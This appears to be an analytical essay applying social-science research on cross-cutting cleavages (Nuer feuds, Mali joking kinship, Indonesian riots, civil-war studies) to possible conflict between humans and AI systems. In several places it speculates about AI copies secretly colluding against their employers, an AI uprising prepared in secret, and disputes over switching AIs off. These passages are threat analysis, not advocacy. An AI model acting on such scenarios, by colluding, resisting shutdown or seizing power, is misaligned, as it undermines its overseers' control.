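The people who use these models often don't know which models they descend from. If the owners of two systems don't know that the systems are related, they can't guard against any sympathy between them. When the American coding company Cursor announced its Composer 2 model in March 2026, it didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese firm Moonshot. ＠IT's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* describes how an outside developer found the name in Cursor's network traffic within a day. Rakuten's case came out through a configuration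 file. Cursor was open about it the next time, and the legal AI firm Harvey has said publicly that it built its first model on Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Governments may undo some of this. The chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure, and to set a standard that would let buyers see which model a product uses. They are concerned about Chinese influence, but if rival states each excluded the other's models, lineage would again follow national borders. That would also remove a possible link between the AIs of opposing blocs.

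It would be hard to remove all such links. Chinese researchers with military ties have trained their own models on the output of American ones, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (NDTV, *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*). In one case, a military intelligence unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. That model isn't part of the GPT lineage if lineage means a common base model, but it may still have picked up some GPT behaviours, and export rules on American models would not cover it.

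### Who counts as a member?

All of these figures assume that we can count AIs. Arbel and colleagues begin with a story in which a person accepts Claude's offer to speed up their home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT service and send out some small Qwen agents. Along the way, one of the systems gains access to a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent or eighteen, and whether the Qwens are agents at all or more like limbs of the others.

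Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that a court might want to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to the human responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. Thin identity is roughly what one needs to assign an AI to a firm or a nation, but counting AIs as members in the first place requires thick identity, which is much harder to establish. Arbel and colleagues doubt that goals reliably correspond to any one model, running copy or conversation, since a swarm of AIs may share a goal or its members may work against each other.

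The result can change a lot depending on whether we count each copy or each model as a member. Suppose each of two firms employs 50 humans, and one runs 90 copies of its own model while the other runs 10 copies of a different one. If each copy is a member, V is 0.44 and Selway's index is 0.56. If each model is a member, there is one AI in each firm and the index is 1. The firm with 10 copies could also raise the copy-based index to 1 within a day by renting enough computers to run 90 copies, even if nobody's loyalties changed. If both firms ran the same model and we counted it as one member, it would belong to both firms at once. The index can't be used in that case, because Selway assumes that nobody belongs to two groups on the same division.

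Download counts don't solve the problem, because one download can supply a thousand running copies or none. Users downloaded Qwen models about 2 billion times from Hugging Face in 2026, and more than 3 billion times including other platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

We also have to decide which nation each copy belongs to. ＠IT points out that an American company can run a Chinese model on American servers without sending any data to China. Suppose two states each have 50 humans and 50 AIs, and 30 of the AIs working in one state descend from models trained in the other. The index is 1 if we classify AIs by where they work and 0.69 if we classify them by where their developer trained them. For most disputes the place of work seems the better guide, because the local employer instructs the AI and can switch it off. The country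 of training matters more if the worry is that a developer hid some loyalty in the model during training.

Even with an agreed count, members differ in power. ＠IT reports that in July 2026, American firms sent 58% of their tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) on the routing service OpenRouter to Chinese models. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that Chinese models took 89% of what American enterprises spent on open models, but 凤凰网 adds that open models were only 4% of their total spending on models, so Chinese open models received less than 4% of the money. The token and spending shares differ partly because OpenRouter's users are not typical of American business, and partly because open models are cheaper. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), published by 观察者网, reports from the same survey that open models cost about $0.13 per million tokens on average and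 closed ones about $0.70. Whether Chinese lineages are a large or small presence in American firms depends on whether one weights them by tokens or by spending.

The choice of weights also matters for the human–AI line. 观察者网 reports that AI agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so weighting members by activity would give the AIs there far more weight than the humans. Weighting by property would give the hundred AIs in the example above no weight, and V would be undefined because its formula would divide by zero. For a struggle over power, the best weight would be how much each member could help its side win. Nobody knows how to measure that for AIs, and it would change with each new model.

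Both measures also treat all disagreements as equally large. Gordon and colleagues show how this can mislead with an example in which three factions hold positions on two questions, and the two closest factions set policy halfway between them. The third faction then comes to agree with one of the others on the first question but moves further from both on the second. Rae and Taylor's measure rises from 0 to 1/3, although the third faction is now about 3.5 units from the policy instead of 2.9. Similarly, a firm could give its AIs and its human staff the same stake in its profits while retraining made the AIs' other goals stranger, and the measure would reflect only the shared stake.

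Selway's index also measures only two divisions at a time. Suppose one firm has its 50 humans in Norway and its 50 AIs in Iceland, and another firm has the reverse. Firm, nation and the human–AI line all cross-cut one another perfectly, so each of the three pairs scores 1. Yet no human lives in the same country as her own firm's AIs. In a conflict where both firm and country mattered, every human would have to choose between the AIs she works with and the AIs in her own country.

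Loyalty is the hardest thing to measure. An employee can be on a firm's payroll and pass its secrets to a competitor, and an AI can do a firm's work without caring whether the firm survives. The measures record formal membership, which shows where a human and an AI could be on the same side. Selway's index for two mixed firms would still be 1 if all hundred AIs had quietly agreed to help one another against both employers.

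## Why would overlapping memberships dampen conflict?

People who share a church or an employer can still fight each other, so shared membership alone doesn't explain why they would hold back. Sociologists, anthropologists and political scientists have offered several explanations. Each depends on an assumption about the people involved, such as that they care about more than one group or expect to meet their opponents again, and these assumptions may not hold for AIs.

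The German sociologist Georg Simmel, writing around 1900, described people as standing where several social circles intersect. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* retells his example of merchants, who band together over commercial law and price levels but compete with each other for customers. Simmel thought such competition could contribute to the unity of the wider group. But he also thought that someone who belongs to several circles loses the certainty of belonging to just one, and may end up in conflict with himself.

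The American sociologist E. A. Ross wrote in 1920 that society is "sewn together by its inner conflicts" (quoted in Ghaziani and Kretschmer, *Infighting and Insurrection*, 2019). In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), the political scientist Schattschneider quotes a longer passage in which Ross claims that every conflict interferes with every other unless their lines coincide. A society with a dozen oppositions running in all directions could then be safer than one split along a single line. The word "interferes" doesn't specify how this happens, and there are at least four accounts of it.

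### How overlapping ties could restrain people

The anthropologist Max Gluckman looked at communities that had feuds but no courts. His 1955 lecture "The Peace in the Feud", cited here in its Russian translation, *Мир в междоусобном противостоянии* (Gluckman, 2011), draws on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's research among the Nuer, cattle herders of the upper Nile. Nuer tribes could have 60,000 members or more, but they had no chief who could give orders. When a man was killed, his relatives through the male line had to avenge him or obtain cattle as compensation.

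But these relatives often lived scattered among other families, and no man could marry a woman of his own clan. A man's mother and wife therefore came from other groups, and either group might be the enemy in the next feud. If his relatives were planning revenge on his wife's family, he had good reasons to urge them to take the cattle instead. His wife could make his life unpleasant. Custom also obliged her brother to help the couple's children, and the Nuer dreaded a curse from a mother's brother more than almost any other. Gluckman also supposed, though Evans-Pritchard had not said so, that families were more willing to settle when one of their own lived among the avengers and might be killed.

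Political scientists call a similar pull on voters cross-pressure. Seymour Martin Lipset, quoted by Gordon and colleagues, wrote in 1960 that someone whose groups all push him towards the same political choice is much less likely to tolerate other opinions. People whose groups pull them in different directions, he argued, have an interest in keeping political conflict mild. David Truman had argued in 1951 that members of an interest group also belong to other groups with other aims, so leaders who push too hard risk dividing their own followers.

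Another explanation, which Coser (1956) argues for in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, is that people who belong to many groups bring only part of themselves to each quarrel. A tenant in Weston who is also a Protestant, a parent and a member of the brass band has to divide her few free evenings among several disputes with different opponents. People who can quarrel whenever they need to also tend to keep to the matter at hand, because they haven't built up old grievances. Coser suggested that the more conflicts there are, the less intense each will be.

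In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, the psychologist Brewer (1999) adds that a member of many groups depends less on any one of them for a sense of belonging. She expects hostility to be most likely where a single division, such as religion, splits a society into two large groups.

A third explanation is that today's opponent may be tomorrow's ally. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with their three equal factions, now placed at corners of a square with sides of length 1. Any two can govern, and they set policy halfway between them. If B and C share the corner opposite A, they get everything they want, and policy is √2, or about 1.41, away from A. If C moves to a corner next to both A and B, it may govern with either. When C chooses B, policy is √1.25, or about 1.12, away from A. When C chooses A, policy is that same distance from B. Neither A nor B can count on being in power, but each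 can expect to govern again, and a group that expects another turn has less reason to revolt.

Overlapping memberships may have dampened conflict in Britain between 1688 and 1742. Landowners and the government's creditors disagreed about taxes, but landowners who favoured religious toleration were closer to the creditors on religion. In David Stasavage's account, which Gordon and colleagues summarise, the Whigs held their coalition together with compromises over toleration, the succession to the throne and the land tax.

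Elections can moderate conflict even if no coalition changes. Goodin (1975), in *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict*, accepts that cross-cutting cleavages seem to moderate conflict and sets out an explanation based on the search for votes. A socialist party that draws support from both Protestants and Catholics can't take an extreme position on religion without driving away some supporters.

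Finally, people with ties to both sides can mediate. When a Nuer man killed a neighbour, he took shelter with a ritual expert known as the "man of the earth", who negotiated with the dead man's family. The expert couldn't give anyone orders. Custom required the family to refuse compensation at first, and they gave way when he threatened to curse them.

Gluckman's clearest case comes from Elizabeth Colson's study of the Tonga in what is now Zambia. A man of the Antelope clan killed a man of the Lion clan. The British authorities imprisoned the killer, but the Lions still broke off relations with the Antelopes living nearby, and women who had married into the other clan could no longer live with their husbands or cook for them. Then the child of an Antelope woman and a Lion man died. A diviner said the killed man's spirit had caused the death because nobody had paid compensation for his killing.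 The mother pressed her male relatives to settle, the Antelopes made an offer through relatives by marriage, and the two clans made peace after the Antelopes promised cattle.

### When the ties don't hold

Gluckman did not claim that feuds never happened. People still fought when they lived far enough apart or had few ties, and sometimes when they lived close together. The ties also caused quarrels, since men argued with their in-laws and neighbours. In *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura objects that Glickman simplified Gluckman's argument. Glickman replies by calling the claim that ties of kinship and locality limit fighting important but still unsubstantiated. He also doubts that kinship through men mattered as much to the Nuer as Gluckman assumed. The Tonga case can't settle whether such ties limit fighting, because we can't learn from one case how often they fail.

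Coser thought many overlapping groups would be a safeguard only in a flexible society, where people can make rival claims openly and change the rules in response. In close-knit groups, people suppress quarrels because they fear for the relationship. Hostility builds up, and when a fight breaks out, they fight over the old grievances as well as the new one. Groups in a constant struggle with outsiders demand their members' complete loyalty, and they tend to respond to dissent by splitting or forcing the dissenters out. Rigid societies may offer people substitute targets for their anger, which relieves the tension without removing its cause. Coser concluded that such societies are endangered more by their rigidity, which lets hostility collect along one line, than by conflict itself.

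He also required that the two sides still share the basic values on which their relationship rests. A dispute between tenants and landlords can produce better rules if both sides accept the courts, but it is more likely to split the town if one side rejects them altogether.

Schattschneider objected that Ross had treated all conflicts as equally strong. If some are stronger, they will push the weaker ones aside and unite people who disagree about nearly everything else. American politics before the Civil War, which Gordon and colleagues also discuss, fits his objection well. In the 1830s the two main parties, the Democrats and the Whigs, fought mostly over tariffs and a national bank. Slavery cut across this division. Whigs disagreed about it, and Southern Whigs could join Democrats in keeping abolitionist petitions out of the House of Representatives. By 1854 slavery had displaced economics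 as the main issue. The Whigs collapsed and the Republicans took their place, so the division between the parties no longer cut across the one over slavery, and war began seven years later.

Ross's defenders can accept much of this. Schattschneider himself held that no conflict can become important until people subordinate the ones inconsistent with it, so overlapping divisions are at least an obstacle a large conflict has to overcome. A conflict between humans and AIs would have to displace the conflicts between firms and between states. Schattschneider thought in 1957 that nationalism might be the greatest divisive force in the world, and it would be hard to displace now.

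Political scientists also disagree about how strong the second division needs to be. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued that it must matter politically, because a disagreement that people settle in private can't restrain them in public. Robert Dahl argued that some divisions must matter less than others if people are to compromise. Both could be right if the second division is the weaker one but still strong enough to change alliances.

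In the model that Gordon and colleagues built to examine such claims, changing the weight of the issues sometimes makes the excluded faction more dissatisfied and sometimes less. They also considered letting a different coalition decide each issue, which can help the least satisfied faction but under some conditions makes matters worse. It can also produce policies that every faction likes less than some alternative. In practice, a majority may keep the same minority out of power indefinitely, however much the two groups' memberships overlap.

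Brewer's reservation is about how people think of their groups. A white American can count all white people and all Americans as her in-group, or only white Americans. In the second case, her in-group is smaller than either of the two groups. When Brewer and a colleague asked more than 200 American students for their five most important groups, membership in religious, ethnic, gender and political groups was essentially uncorrelated. The students' groups therefore overlapped, but this doesn't show whether a Catholic student treated a Baptist on her course as one of "us".

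### Which of these would restrain an AI?

None of these writers had AI systems in mind, so what follows is analysis of what their arguments imply, not a set of findings.

Suppose two rival freight companies each employ human dispatchers and drivers and use AIs to plan the routes. An AI assigned to one company has human colleagues, but they restrain it only if it would lose something by turning on them. It might care what happens to them because its developer trained it to, or it might need them to do its work. Humans usually form such attachments by dealing with the same people for years. An AI that starts each shift with no memory of the last may not form them, although its owner could let it keep a record of past dealings.

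Brewer's reservation applies here too. An AI might think of its group as "the AIs at this company", which would exclude both the dispatchers and the competitor's AIs. If training had instead made it care about people in general, it would avoid harming dispatchers at either company, and sharing an employer would add little. Its restraint would then come from successful training, so it wouldn't show that cross-cutting ties restrain AIs.

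An AI with a single objective, such as delivering as much freight as possible, has no second loyalty that could conflict with the first, but it can still need people. The Nuer kept the peace with their neighbours partly because each group had to drive its cattle across the other's land to reach water. An AI that needs drivers to move freight has a similar reason to stay on good terms with them, but it loses that reason once the company buys driverless lorries.

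Running many copies of an AI may also weaken cross-pressure if the copies all want the largest total benefit. Suppose 1,000 workers are considering a fight from which each would gain 1, but 50 of them have friends on the other side whose suffering would mean a loss of 4 for each of the 50. If the workers are human, those 50 would each end up 3 worse off, so they would plead for a settlement. If the workers are copies of one AI that all want the largest total, the 50 would favour the fight as much as the others do, because the total gain of 1,000 would exceed the total loss of 200. Gluckman's explanation relies on disagreement within each side, which these copies would not have. Copies that each valued their own working relationships would behave more like the human workers.

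Coser's point about divided energies also fits AIs poorly. An owner can give each dispute its own copy of an AI, which needn't think about anything else. Computing power is limited, so each of ten disputes will get less of it than a single dispute would, but no copy has to be like a tenant on rent strike who goes to the same church as the landlord. An AI may also be more completely bound to its firm than a human employee is. If its developer also employs it, one firm owns it, trains it, gives it all its work and decides whether it keeps running.

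The prospect of future alliances could restrain an AI, even one with a single objective, if it expects to be around for them. Suppose one freight company's AI could ruin the other company and gain 10 at once, while each later round of cooperation would bring it 3. If δ is the probability, after each round, that there will be another, then holding back is worth

3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ)

This comes to 27 if δ is 0.9, well above 10, but only 7 if δ is 0.7. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next month has a low δ, unless it cares about what its successor will achieve. But if outsiders can't tell an AI's copies apart, all of them may lose their future partners when one breaks a promise. Copies that care about each other's success then have more to lose than a single human worker does.

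However, this works only if the AI benefits from the alliance. If the two freight companies make peace and share a warehouse, their owners profit and the AIs are still property. AIs don't vote either, so the socialist party in Goodin's example would have no reason to moderate its position for their sake. If AIs have interests of their own, they could lose every decision about those interests whichever company did better. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Gordon and colleagues cite, thought that permanent outsiders have more reason to obstruct the system or act outside the constitution. Dividing AIs among firms would not remove that reason.

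Mediation depends less on an AI's motives. An AI could hold an office rather like that of the man of the earth, and two companies might well let it settle a dispute about damaged goods. It would need both companies' trust, but not friends on either side or a long future. A quarrel between humans and AIs would be harder to mediate, because humans might suspect an AI of favouring other AIs, and AIs might suspect a human of favouring other humans. The nearest equivalent of the Antelope women who married Lions may be engineers who have worked with a model for years and would lose something if relations broke down. They could press other humans to settle, but it isn't clear who would press the AIs.

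Coser's warning about rigid groups seems to apply to developer blocs that are racing each other. A firm or state in a constant struggle would want full commitment from its staff and its AIs, and would tolerate few objections from either. Nobody knows whether AIs could build up anything like resentment, but part of the warning applies even if they can't. Coser thought that rigid societies lose a useful signal of trouble when they suppress conflict. Similarly, a developer that trains its AIs never to object loses one way of finding out what they are inclined to do.

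Coser's requirement that the parties share basic values may be the hardest to meet. An AI and its owner can disagree about a delivery route without damaging their relationship. A disagreement about whether the owner may switch the AI off concerns the basis of that relationship, and Coser expected such conflicts to be disruptive.

Many of the ties between humans and AIs would restrain only the humans. A dispatcher who can no longer plan routes herself will oppose switching off the AI that does it, and so will the company's customers, but the AI may manage without her. Among the Nuer, by contrast, the dependence was mutual. If only humans are dependent, they will probably disagree among themselves about any campaign against AIs. This makes them less likely to start a fight along the human–AI line, but also less likely to act together if AIs start one.

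Owners could make the dependence more mutual by leaving people in charge of things that the AIs need, such as electricity, repairs and payments. This would give even an AI with a single objective a reason to avoid conflict with people. But it would cost money, and a company that did it would have to compete with others that had automated those jobs too.

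## Do cross-cutting ties reduce conflict in practice?

Political scientists have tested whether cross-cutting ties reduce conflict by studying civil wars, elections and riots, and the answer depends on which they studied. Countries with cross-cutting divisions seem to have fewer civil wars. In Indonesian cities, however, violence between Muslims and Christians was greater where the two groups shared neighbourhoods than where they lived apart.

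The studies of wars and riots mostly use survey data on people's religion, language, income and address. Such data can show that a Muslim and a Christian earn the same and live in the same street, but not whether they have ever spoken. Gluckman, by contrast, explained peace among the Nuer by ties between in-laws, who knew each other personally.

### Civil wars

Gubler and Selway (2012) argue in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* that in a society with cross-cutting cleavages, it is harder for a rebel leader to find people who will give up their ordinary lives and fight, possibly for years. They tested the argument on data from over 100 countries.

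Suppose that in Easton, where every Catholic rents, the Catholics also live together on one side of a river. A Catholic rebel can appeal to their shared grievance about rents. He can reach the whole group by walking down a few streets, hide among sympathisers, and count on neighbours to shun anyone who refuses to join. In Weston, half of the Catholics own land and have no complaint about rents. If Weston's Catholics also live among Protestants, a rebel there will find it harder to reach them or to punish those who refuse to join.

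Rebellion was less likely in countries where cleavages were more cross-cutting. *Crosscutting cleavages and ethno-communal violence* (Gubler, Selway and Varshney, 2016) reports a similar pattern within India. Strong demands for secession have come only from states where ethnicity, religion and region coincide, such as Nagaland and Mizoram.

In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) used surveys from 76 countries to study a different overlap, between people's ethnic identity and their norms, values and attitudes. Ethnicity helped to predict people's values, but values varied more within ethnic groups than between them. Even so, civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more.

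The two studies used different measures and reached compatible results, which makes each more believable. But Desmet and colleagues also found less overlap in richer countries, which have fewer civil wars for many other reasons, such as better jobs for young men. Part of the apparent effect of overlap could therefore be an effect of wealth. Researchers can adjust for income, but only to the extent that they can measure what it changes.

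A country could also have fewer ethnic wars without having less conflict, because class conflict could replace them. Siroky and Hechter, in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, ask why some countries are prone to ethno-nationalist conflict and others to class conflict, given that everyone belongs to both an ethnic group and a class. Where every ethnic group has both rich and poor members, a would-be rebel might do better by appealing to the poor of all groups than to a single ethnic group.

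An uprising by AIs would take planning, so it would probably resemble a civil war more than a riot. But some of the obstacles to civil war that Gubler and Selway describe arise because rebels have to recruit people one at a time from a scattered group. A rebel who could make ten thousand copies of the first recruit would have little trouble recruiting. AIs in rival firms could also exchange messages without being near each other, if their owners left a channel open. The lack of a common cause is the obstacle most likely to apply to AIs too.

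### Joking cousins and mixed marriages

*Natural and Field Experiments* (Dunning 2008) reports that political parties in Mali did not form along ethnic lines and that ethnicity was a poor guide to how people voted. One suggested reason is a custom called cousinage, or joking kinship. Malian families long ago formed alliances with families of other surnames, some of them in other ethnic groups. When a Keita meets a Coulibaly, they may exchange a standard set of jokes as if they were cousins, even if they are strangers. Keita is a Malinké name and Coulibaly a Bambara one, so the tie crosses an ethnic boundary.

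Dunning and Harrison (2009), in *Cross-cutting cleavages and ethnic voting*, tested whether such ties affect how people judge politicians. They filmed two actors giving the same campaign speech and showed it to people across Bamako, Mali's capital, changing only the surname they gave for the politician. In Mali a surname reveals both a person's ethnic group and his joking cousins, so the researchers could randomize whether the politician belonged to the viewer's ethnic group and whether he was the viewer's joking cousin. Some viewers heard no surname, and others heard their own.

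The method depended on viewers recognising the relationship. In early trials they identified the politician's ethnic group correctly 75% of the time, but they often mistook cousins for non-cousins or the reverse. Even Malians who know the custom well disagree about some pairs of surnames. So the researchers interviewed local informants, revised their list of more than 200 surnames, and kept the pairs that nearly everyone recognises. They also recruited people wherever they could find them, and ended up with too few women.

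Dunning and Harrison found that voters thought a politician's promises more credible if he belonged to their ethnic group or was their joking cousin. Neither tie dominated the other. A politician could therefore gain trust outside his own ethnic group, which helps explain why ethnicity had so little influence on votes.

The researchers assigned the surnames at random, so earlier differences between viewers can't explain the result. That is a great advantage over comparing countries. But slightly greater trust in a politician's promises doesn't show that voters were less likely to fight. In 2008 Dunning described ethnic conflict in Mali as persistently low. Joking kinship didn't prevent the rebellion that began in the north in 2012, or the communal killings that followed in the centre of the country.

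Marriage can work in a similar way. President Yayi of Benin had married into another ethnic group, and Adida found that people from his wife's group supported him more when a survey drew attention to her ethnicity. This shows only that such a tie can win votes, which is much less than Gluckman claimed for marriage among the Nuer.

The political scientist Lilliana Mason argues that American voters whose party matches their religion, race and ideology are angrier with the other party than voters with mixed identities, even when their policy views are much the same. Lipset's idea of cross-pressure would predict this. However, Americans choose their party and, to some extent, their church, so some may have aligned the two because they were already angry.

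### Muslims and Christians in Indonesia

The most detailed test of whether cross-cutting cleavages reduce riots comes from Indonesia. Conflicts in the few years after the dictator Suharto fell in 1998 killed an estimated 15,604 people, and about 40% of the violence was between religious groups.

Gubler and colleagues compared 246 districts in 15 provinces between 1997 and 2014. They counted incidents of violence between Muslims and Christians, and the resulting deaths, using a database compiled from more than 120 local news sources. Some incidents began with a deliberate insult, such as a pig's head thrown into a mosque, and others with a couple dating across religious lines. They took data on people's religion, relative wealth and neighbourhood or village from a large health survey, and used it to calculate Selway's index twice for each district, once for religion and income and once for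 religion and place of residence.

Complete data were available for 175 districts. The statistical model adjusted for religious diversity and differences between provinces. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the index, calculated from the model's coefficients.

| What becomes more cross-cutting | Incidents multiplied by | Deaths multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion and income (up 0.2) | 0.94 | 16 |
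| Religion and neighbourhood, urban districts (up 0.3) | 1.76 | 2.5 |
| Religion and village, rural districts (up 0.3) | 1.08 | 0.89 |

An average urban district, with about 5 incidents, would thus have about 9 if its neighbourhoods were more mixed by 0.3. Where Muslims and Christians had similar incomes, incidents were no more frequent (the 0.94 in the first row is statistically indistinguishable from 1) but, oddly, far more people died.

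### Why mixing might make riots worse

Gubler and colleagues argue that rebellions need followers committed to a long war, but riots don't. A riot may last only a few days, and its instigators usually start with their own friends, relatives and neighbours. Members of a majority often start riots too, whereas civil wars almost always begin with a disadvantaged minority.

Suppose a fairly prosperous majority makes up 90% of a district. If the minority is poor, it competes for work mainly with the poorest members of the majority. The minority may resent the barriers that hold it back, but it is too small to gain much from a riot, and Gubler and colleagues expect it to turn to secession more often. If the minority is as prosperous as the majority, the two compete at every level, from farm work to the civil service. Rich and poor members of the majority may then all feel that their position is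 threatened, so an instigator can seek followers among nearly 90% of the population.

They see this pattern in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where in 1921 white people of every class attacked a wealthy black district and killed several hundred people. Richer whites helped supply machine guns, and poorer ones did most of the fighting on the ground.

Poso, one of the two Indonesian cities most prone to riots, had a similar history. The Dutch colonial government had favoured Christians, who still held most state jobs in the 1970s. Muslim migrants then gained many of those jobs, and other Muslim migrants planted cocoa, which was increasingly profitable. By the 1990s the two groups were roughly equal, in a place with few large private employers. The Asian financial crisis brought unemployment of up to 50%, and in 1998 the groups also fought over the post of district head, who gave out contracts and jobs, and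 large riots followed.

Mixed neighbourhoods seem to have different effects in cities and in villages. People in a village usually know each other, and a Christian family may depend on its Muslim neighbours. City neighbours may share only a staircase. They may take the smell of someone's cooking or the noise of a wedding as an insult, and have no friend on the other side who could explain it. City mosques and churches also draw people from many neighbourhoods, so either side can call on people from far away who don't know their victims.

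The worst killing took place where the groups lived apart. In rural North Maluku, one district had sixteen villages of Muslim settlers and eleven of indigenous Christians. In October 1999 the Christians destroyed all sixteen Muslim villages and drove out about 16,000 people. Revenge attacks brought the death toll to almost 2,000. Mixing seems to have reduced violence in the countryside during the worst years. From 1997 to 2003, a rise of 0.3 in the mixing of rural districts was associated with about a third fewer incidents and 83% fewer deaths.

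### How much the Indonesian results can bear

The 16 in the table is only a rough estimate, with a margin of error from about 5 to about 50. Gubler and colleagues print 7.57 instead, but their formula, e^(13.926 × 0.2), gives about 16.2. The same coefficient implies that moving a district from one end of the index to the other would multiply deaths by more than a million, which is implausible. A single district accounts for 1,992 of the roughly 6,300 deaths in the data, and most districts had no religious violence, so a few districts with many deaths probably have a large influence on the estimate.

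From 2004 to 2014, when there was less violence, none of the relationships is statistically distinguishable from zero. The data also couldn't show whether people rioted because they felt threatened, competed for jobs or lived among strangers. The explanation rests on case histories that Gubler and colleagues already knew when they wrote it.

The researchers expect the result to hold only under certain conditions. In a country where the majority was poor, they would expect similar incomes across groups to reduce riots, because a richer minority would give a large and resentful majority a reason to attack. Timing may also matter. Muslims and Christians in Poso had become economic equals within a generation and then went through a financial crisis. Groups that had been equal for a century might behave differently, and the study can't separate the effect of equality from the effect of recent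 change.

Even with these doubts, the Indonesian study is some evidence against the idea that mixing humans and AIs in every firm would prevent conflict. Suppose a bank uses AIs as clerks, analysts and managers. Occupation would cut across the human–AI line, but humans at every grade would compete with AIs. An instigator seeking people to wreck data centres could then recruit well-paid analysts as well as clerks. The comparison with Indonesia is imperfect, because AIs own nothing and the humans' complaint might be against the bank. But the bank example does fit the condition of a prosperous majority facing new competition at every level.

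The difference between towns and villages also suggests that the kind of contact people have with AIs may matter. A nurse who has worked with one system for years has a different kind of contact from a customer who speaks to a new one every time he rings the bank. Varshney found that Indian cities with established ties between Hindus and Muslims avoided riots. Those ties required deliberate effort by political leaders or a particular local history, and living close together was not enough to produce them.

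### Ties that bind only one side

Kyrgyzstan suffered a major outbreak of ethnic violence in 2010. For *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011) surveyed 2,700 citizens there in two rounds between September 2010 and January 2011, using both experiments and ordinary survey questions. They argue that cross-cutting cleavages alone are not enough to produce cooperation. Cooperation also depends on whether the ties are mutual and at what level of society the divisions cross, both of which affect how people respond when political leaders offer them an alliance.

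An invented case shows why mutual ties could matter. Suppose that half of Weston's Catholics are tenants and half are landowners, as before, but that all of its Protestants own land. A Catholic landowner now has Protestant allies on rents and may hesitate to join a Catholic campaign against Protestants. The Protestants all have the same interest in rents, so landholding gives none of them a reason to break with other Protestants. Joking kinship in Mali, by contrast, is mutual, since a Keita and a Coulibaly are each other's cousins.

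Property divides only humans and lineage divides only AIs, so both would be one-sided in this sense. Firm and nation are better candidates for mutual ties.

The level at which divisions cross could matter, because people with ties across a divide in one city or firm may have no control over people outside it. *Ethnic Riots and Prosocial Behavior* (Hager, Krakowski and Schaub, 2019) describes how Kyrgyz from outside the city of Osh killed over 400 Uzbeks there in 2010. Friendships between Kyrgyz and Uzbek neighbours in Osh would have done little to restrain men who lived elsewhere. Similarly, AIs and humans who worked well together in one firm could do little about an attack that began in another.

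### Does peace produce the ties?

When mixed places are peaceful, the peace may have come first, because people marry, trade and move house across a group boundary more readily when they aren't afraid. Violence can also destroy mixing. Someone who surveyed North Maluku after October 1999 would have found segregated areas with recent killing, and could have missed that the killing caused some of the segregation. The villages were already separate, which probably contributed to the violence, but the attack then drove 16,000 more people away from their neighbours.

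Gubler and colleagues calculated their index from surveys taken between 1997 and 2012, most of them after the violence had started, but they report that the values changed little from one survey to the next. Reverse causation also can't easily explain their findings for cities. If riots had driven Muslims and Christians apart, the most violent cities would look segregated, but they looked mixed. The lower death toll in mixed rural districts is weaker evidence, because flight from violence could have produced some of it.

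The worry is greater for comparisons between countries. A government that treats ethnic groups fairly may make civil war less likely, and may also let members of every group grow rich and live where they please. Cross-cutting would then be a sign of good government, and might not itself have prevented war. Hager and colleagues note that scholars of ethnic violence commonly believe riots reduce cooperation between groups, so a war could also create the divisions that make a country look prone to another one.

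Researchers can sometimes get around such problems by using an accident of geography. Armoured military vehicles had played an important part in the Osh riot, and Hager and colleagues used each neighbourhood's distance from them to separate the riot's effects from older differences between neighbourhoods. It is hard to think of an equivalent for the cleavages of a whole country. The Mali experiment avoids the problem for votes because the researchers assigned the surnames. But they couldn't assign the custom of joking kinship itself, so the experiment can't show whether Mali would be more violent without it.

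The same difficulty would arise in studying firms with mixed staffs of humans and AIs. A firm is likely to place its best-behaved AIs among its employees and keep systems it distrusts behind barriers, so good relations in the mixed teams might show only that the firm had chosen well. A fairer test would assign AIs to mixed and separate teams at random, and then give the AIs a reason to turn against the humans.

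### Which kind of conflict?

The case that cross-cutting ties reduce conflict is strongest for civil war. Gubler and Selway's explanation is plausible, and Desmet and colleagues found a related pattern with a different kind of data. But the evidence is observational, so wealth or good government may explain some of the association. It seems reasonable to believe that cross-cutting ties make organised rebellion somewhat less likely, though the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

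The Mali experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, but on a narrower question about elections. It shows that a cross-cutting tie can make people more willing to trust a politician from another group. It doesn't show how often that trust survives once people start killing each other, and Mali's later history is discouraging on that point.

Cross-cutting has no consistent effect on riots. It may reduce them in villages where people depend on one another, but it seems to have made them more common or deadlier in Indonesian cities. The Indonesian finding comes from one country in an exceptional period, so it is weaker evidence than the studies of civil war, but it is enough to reject the claim that overlapping memberships always calm people down.

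A conflict between humans and AIs could take either form, and the form might differ between the two sides. Angry crowds could attack data centres with little planning, and more people might have a motive if AIs were in every workplace. AIs that meant to seize power would have to prepare in secret, so the research on civil war is the closer comparison for them, but it describes rebels who had to persuade other people to join.

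## Does inequality between groups turn a division into conflict?

Selway's index shows that all of Easton's Catholics are tenants, but not whether tenants are worse off than landowners. If they weren't, the town might have two separate groups and little to fight about. Some researchers therefore compare what groups have, and think a division is more likely to turn violent when one group has much less than another. Others reply that almost every society has people with reason to rebel, and that wars start where rebels can pay for an army and hide it.

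### Inequality between groups and between individuals

The development economist Frances Stewart, in her lecture *Horizontal inequalities* (2000), gave the name "horizontal inequality" to inequality of wealth, power or status between groups. She complained that researchers measured inequality only between individuals or households, which she called vertical inequality.

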